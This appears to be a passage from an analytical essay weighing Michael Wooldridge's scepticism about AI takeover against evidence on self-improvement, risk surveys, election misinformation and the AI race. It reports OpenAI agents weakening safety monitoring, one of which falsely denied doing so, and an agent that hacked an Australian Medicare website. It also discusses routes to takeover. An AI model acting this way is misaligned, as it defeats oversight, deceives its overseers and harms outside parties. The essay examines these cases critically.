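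That alone does not produce runaway growth. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If each later round adds 80% as much as the one before it, the total gain will never exceed 50 points. If each adds 120% as much, ten rounds will add about 260 points and the gains will keep growing. The dispute, including Thorstad's objection, is largely about which case is closer to the truth. Bales and colleagues mention a different doubt, raised by Peter Salib, that an AI system that could not control its successor's goals might treat building one as a danger to avoid.

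In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in late November, The News International covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

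The two statements can both be true. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Automating only part of the work also limits the gain. If writing code took up 30% of researchers' time and AI cut that to nothing, research would go only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% would take as long as before. Google DeepMind's figures support Wooldridge's view that there is no runaway progress at present. But "deeply implausible" is a strong phrase for the later stages of a process that, according to one of the company's own leaders, has begun.

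Some sceptics argue that computing has fundamental limits, but as Yampolskiy points out, a limit is reassuring only if it is no higher than human ability. More importantly, Wooldridge could be right about the singularity and still be wrong about a takeover, because a takeover doesn't require runaway improvement. Bales and colleagues describe two other routes. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of merely capable systems might gain power by cooperating. People might also hand over power bit by bit because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

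### A small chance of an enormous loss

When Bi asked why the fear had gained such a following, Wooldridge answered that most people accept that the story is "not tremendously plausible", but that it would be the worst thing ever if it happened. Multiplying the small probability by the huge loss, he said, makes it seem worth thinking about. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. Gowers uses the same calculation to argue for research, since cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

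This arithmetic is valid, and governments routinely prepare for unlikely disasters. The reasoning becomes suspect when the loss has no upper limit. Yampolskiy multiplies "even a tiniest probability" by the infinite value of the universe and concludes that the mathematics is against the sceptics. By that method, any danger with a probability above zero would deserve unlimited effort, even an invented one, so the method cannot help anyone choose between dangers. The figure of eight million involves no infinities, but it depends on the one-in-a-thousand probability, which nobody has measured.

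Many people who worry about AI takeover would put the probability far higher. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher cited by Bales and colleagues, in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher leaving Anthropic gave a similar figure for the next ten years alone. Gowers notes that in some circles 30% within five years is "not an extreme position".

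Other forecasters are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist in the tournament gave 3%. People who choose to work on AI safety were probably more worried than average to begin with, and a good record of predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out. I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers, but even a 0.38% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

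Wooldridge is right that most of those asked think a catastrophe unlikely, but he is wrong if he means that they think the risk negligible or that the case for concern depends on a tiny probability.

### Frankenstein

Wooldridge also told Bi that the fear appeals to something "almost primal" in human nature. He said that having something you created and nurtured turn on you is the ultimate nightmare for parents and the plot of *Frankenstein*. Bi compared people who worry about extinction to Christians who expected the end of the world, and Wooldridge agreed. Michael I. Jordan, another prominent machine learning researcher, made a related complaint in an October 2026 interview by Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He called superintelligence "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd one, and said that letting such talk dominate public debate was very harmful.

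This may well explain why films about killer robots are popular, but it isn't evidence about whether such robots are a real danger. A frightening story can be true, and Bi himself said that the religious comparison did not show the risk to be unreal. The resemblance is also weaker than it seems, because Frankenstein's creature turns on its maker out of loneliness and resentment, whereas the machine in Russell's argument has no grievance and may destroy people because its objective did not include them.

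Both sides can use explanations of this kind, but they don't make a takeover any more or less likely. Yampolskiy suggests that sceptics have careers and share options to protect, or dislike thinking of a machine as cleverer than themselves. Gowers admits that he put off studying the subject partly because he feared what he might then feel obliged to do.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

When Wooldridge gave his two interviews, the argument was mostly about hypothetical machines. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A few days later, ABC News reported on two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the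 agents tried too hard to complete their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Whether or not these agents have minds, they did things their operators did not want, which makes Wooldridge's point about the mind behind the screen much less comforting. Weakening the monitoring is also uncomfortably close to the step in Russell's argument where a system obstructs its own correction. But it need not have happened for Russell's reason. An agent that reads its instructions too broadly could switch off a monitor because the monitor blocked its task, without calculating what would happen if people corrected the agent.

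A takeover would require much more than this. The agents would have to keep people from regaining control, probably across many organisations and for a long time, and the cases that OpenAI described do not show that they could. The Royal Society's synopsis of Wooldridge's February 2026 lecture says that current systems fail many of the most basic tests of rational intelligence. A system that erratic would be bad at coordinating a takeover, though it could still do serious damage if it had access to critical controls. OpenAI published only the cases that it noticed and chose to disclose, so they are a poor guide to how often its agents misbehave.

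## Which harms does he put first, and does talk of extinction crowd them out?

Wooldridge's practical complaint about the takeover story is that it uses up time people need for other dangers.

### The harms on his list

His most detailed example, from the 2023 interview with Evans, is a teenager who has symptoms but is too embarrassed to see a doctor or tell whoever looks after them. The teenager asks a chatbot and gets bad advice. Responsible companies try to catch such questions and have the chatbot decline to answer, but Wooldridge said that users can get round these safeguards without much trouble, and he expected many less responsible companies to enter the market. "People will die as a consequence", he said. The example is plausible, but refusing to answer isn't much of a remedy, because this teenager wasn't going to see a doctor anyway and would be left with no advice at all. A chatbot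 that recognised dangerous symptoms and urged them to get help would do more good.

Wooldridge also worried about anyone being able to obtain a language model without safeguards, a scenario the British government called the "Wild West". A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. He expected misinformation to be a big problem in the coming elections in Britain, the US and India. Language models also make the micro-targeting that Bakir described in the third Christmas Lecture cheaper. A campaign that once wrote one message for each of a dozen groups can now have a model write a different one for every voter. Wooldridge wanted social media companies to do more to stop obvious falsehoods from spreading, and did not think concern for free speech excused them.

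The other two harms, workplace monitoring and bias, can occur without anyone intending them. An employer who only wants a more productive office may come to rely on software to rate the staff. If the software was trained mostly on data about one kind of employee, it might give everyone else lower ratings, and they might never find out why.

### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good hired the consultancy Dewey Square Group to measure how often chatbots give bad advice about voting, a subject where anyone can look up the right answer. The consultancy put common voter questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The project collected 151,872 answers across 63 closely fought races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With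 Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that story, 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. NPR also tested five chatbots itself, and four produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed.

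Error rates on voting questions ranged from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude, with Copilot at one in four. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers. McQue reported that the nonprofit said it got comparable results from the ordinary website. A separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 12% of answers to general questions in English could mislead voters. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for election day.

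These figures support Wooldridge's complaint that companies release products without proper safeguards. The gap between the best and worst chatbots also suggests that the weaker companies could do much better, since the correct dates were public. But the errors resemble the teenager's bad advice more than tailored disinformation, because nobody set out to deceive anyone. The tests also counted misleading answers, so they don't show how many voters were misled. Some people who get a deadline from a chatbot will check it on an official website, and others would have got a wrong date from a friend anyway. Gardner also reports significant gaps between answers in English and in Spanish, as Wooldridge's warning about bias would lead us to expect.

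### The distraction claim

Wooldridge told Evans that the existential threat can "suck all the air out of the room", and that there is a danger that "nothing else ever gets discussed" even though AI is already causing harm. He repeated this to Bi in 2025 and credited the phrase to a colleague. He also thought the debate had calmed down since the excitement over ChatGPT and was now more about actual risks.

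The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms. This is a causal claim, so supporting it requires showing that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would, not just that extinction gets a lot.

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms can mean two things, either of which could be true without the other. It can mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about, say, biased software. It can also mean that governments, foundations and researchers spend money and time on extinction, including on lawmaking, that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.

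### Does it change what the public worries about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the US. One group read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

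The extinction headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones.

One result did fit Wooldridge's view. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It also did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

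This is good evidence that one fear does not simply drive out the other, at least just after people have read a few headlines. Months of news coverage might work differently. The ratings also don't quite capture Wooldridge's image of a room running out of air, because a person can rate every danger highly, while a news programme or a parliamentary debate has limited time. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat chatbots as human, likewise concludes that the study leaves questions about funding, expertise and regulation open.

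### Does it change what governments do?

Wooldridge was specialist adviser to a parliamentary inquiry that dealt with this question, according to the Royal Society. He advised the members, but the conclusions in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) are the committee's. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should put more effort into economic opportunities and near-term risks to security and society.

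The committee considered it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. It said the government should keep watching for them, but that this "must not distract it" from opportunities and "more limited immediate risks" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*). The latter included cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee did not rule out a catastrophe and noted that dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and uncontrollably.

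The report supports Wooldridge, but less than it first appears. The committee judged the government's priorities, which doesn't show what the government would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Much of the committee's complaint was about missed business opportunities, and a government that pursues those harder may well do less about worker monitoring or bias. The route to catastrophe that the committee took seriously is also very close to Wooldridge's "Wild West", so work on preventing it would serve both concerns.

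Bi, not Wooldridge, said in their interview that existential risk takes the dominant share of funding, and he gave no figures. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a fuller case that fear of extinction shapes policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in 2023. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Critics of the bill said that such proposals steered American debate towards speculative threats.

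These examples show that talk of extinction has influence, but the distraction claim also requires that it crowd out other harms. The governor rejected SB 1047, and the year after von der Leyen's speech the European Union adopted an AI Act that classes software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk. Bareis and colleagues' "most striking example" is Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, since Musk has long called AI an existential threat. Yet the Trump administration has tried to scrap most state-level regulation of AI, which is not what people who fear extinction were asking for.

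*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the related argument that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and so draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry more about extinction. Money and parliamentary time are limited, so some displacement is likely, but nobody has shown that it is large.

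### The Hindenburg warning

In February 2026 Wooldridge warned of another kind of disaster, which he compared to the Hindenburg. The German airship caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people in front of reporters and film cameras, and passenger airships never recovered. According to a press report quoted in flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, Wooldridge argues that technology companies are so desperate to win customers that they release AI tools before anyone fully understands what they can do or how they might fail. Sooner or later, he warns, one of these tools could cause an accident that destroys confidence in AI all over the world.

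The blog post objects that the disasters are already happening. It lists insurers' algorithms that deny claims, crashes involving Tesla's driving software, and chatbots that push people towards self-harm. It argues that the Hindenburg mattered because it was impossible to ignore, whereas AI's victims suffer separately and companies settle their cases quietly. The post is a polemic with no figures on how common such harms are, and it is unfair to Wooldridge, who had said in 2023 that AI was already doing harm. But its point about visibility is good. A wrong registration deadline or an unfair rating at work won't draw public attention the way a crash does, so a government that waits for a spectacular accident could fail to address most of the harms on Wooldridge's own list.

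An accident that June tested the warning on a small scale. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June it instead broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

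OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

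Confidence in AI did not collapse after the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, replied that AI had exposed its risks but that his government still saw it as "an opportunity", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and gained another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The breach caused no injuries and produced no pictures, so it is a weak test of what a real Hindenburg would do, but it suggests that a smaller accident can lead to regulation without turning a government against the technology. The long delay also fits the objection that AI's failures are easy to miss.

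The breach fits Wooldridge's account of the cause less well. He blamed the rush to release products, but OpenAI had not released this model, which lacked the safeguards of the public ones. The report of the breach also doesn't mention anyone telling the agent to hack anything. Wooldridge could fairly answer that the company was still at fault for running the model without those safeguards. Even so, the case is hard to classify as either the misuse he worries about or the loss of control he thinks implausible.

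### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain the commercial pressure behind the Hindenburg warning. Wooldridge published a popular book on the subject in May 2026. According to the publisher's description, Hachette's *Life Lessons from Game Theory* (2026), the book explains what makes cooperation possible, and its examples include overfishing in the Atlantic and advertising wars between brands. The description also mentions the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

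Suppose two AI companies each choose between slowing down to test their products and racing to release them. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and company A's result comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, because it takes some of B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing. A promise to slow down doesn't help, since each company gains by breaking it.

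A fine would change the result if it took more than 1 point, on average, from a company that races. With a fine of 2, a company whose rival slows gets 2 points for racing and 3 for slowing. If the rival races, it gets 0 for racing and 1 for slowing. Both companies then slow. But if the regulator catches only half of offenders, the average fine is 1, which only cancels the gain from racing.

Companies that compete repeatedly might manage without a regulator. Suppose each of two companies goes slowly until the other races, then races in every later round. The first to race gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it gains nothing on average if there is always at least an even chance of another round. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, and it fails if the winner of one round can put the loser out of business.

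Fear of catastrophe could also change the game. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that players who think doom very unlikely may prefer racing together to pausing together, in which case there is no dilemma to solve. To see the opposite case in the table, suppose any race, by one company or both, has an even chance of leaving both with nothing. Racing against a company that slows now brings an average of 2, which is worse than the 3 for slowing. Racing against a company that races brings 1, which is still better than the 0.5 for slowing. A company should therefore slow if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. The problem is then one of trust, and inspections might solve it without fines. Companies that share Wooldridge's view of a takeover would not see the game this way, so they would still need outside pressure.

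Stuart Russell described the same trap at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he believes the CEO of every leading AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its CEO. Russell thinks the race could end in human extinction, and said that for governments to allow it is "a total dereliction of duty".

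Wooldridge told Evans that AI's present harms need regulation and governance, so he and Russell agree on part of the remedy. They differ on what the rules have to prevent. A fine can discourage a company from releasing a product that might cause an ordinary accident, but nobody could collect one after an extinction. Preventing the extinction Russell fears would therefore need rules that stop a dangerous system before a company builds it.
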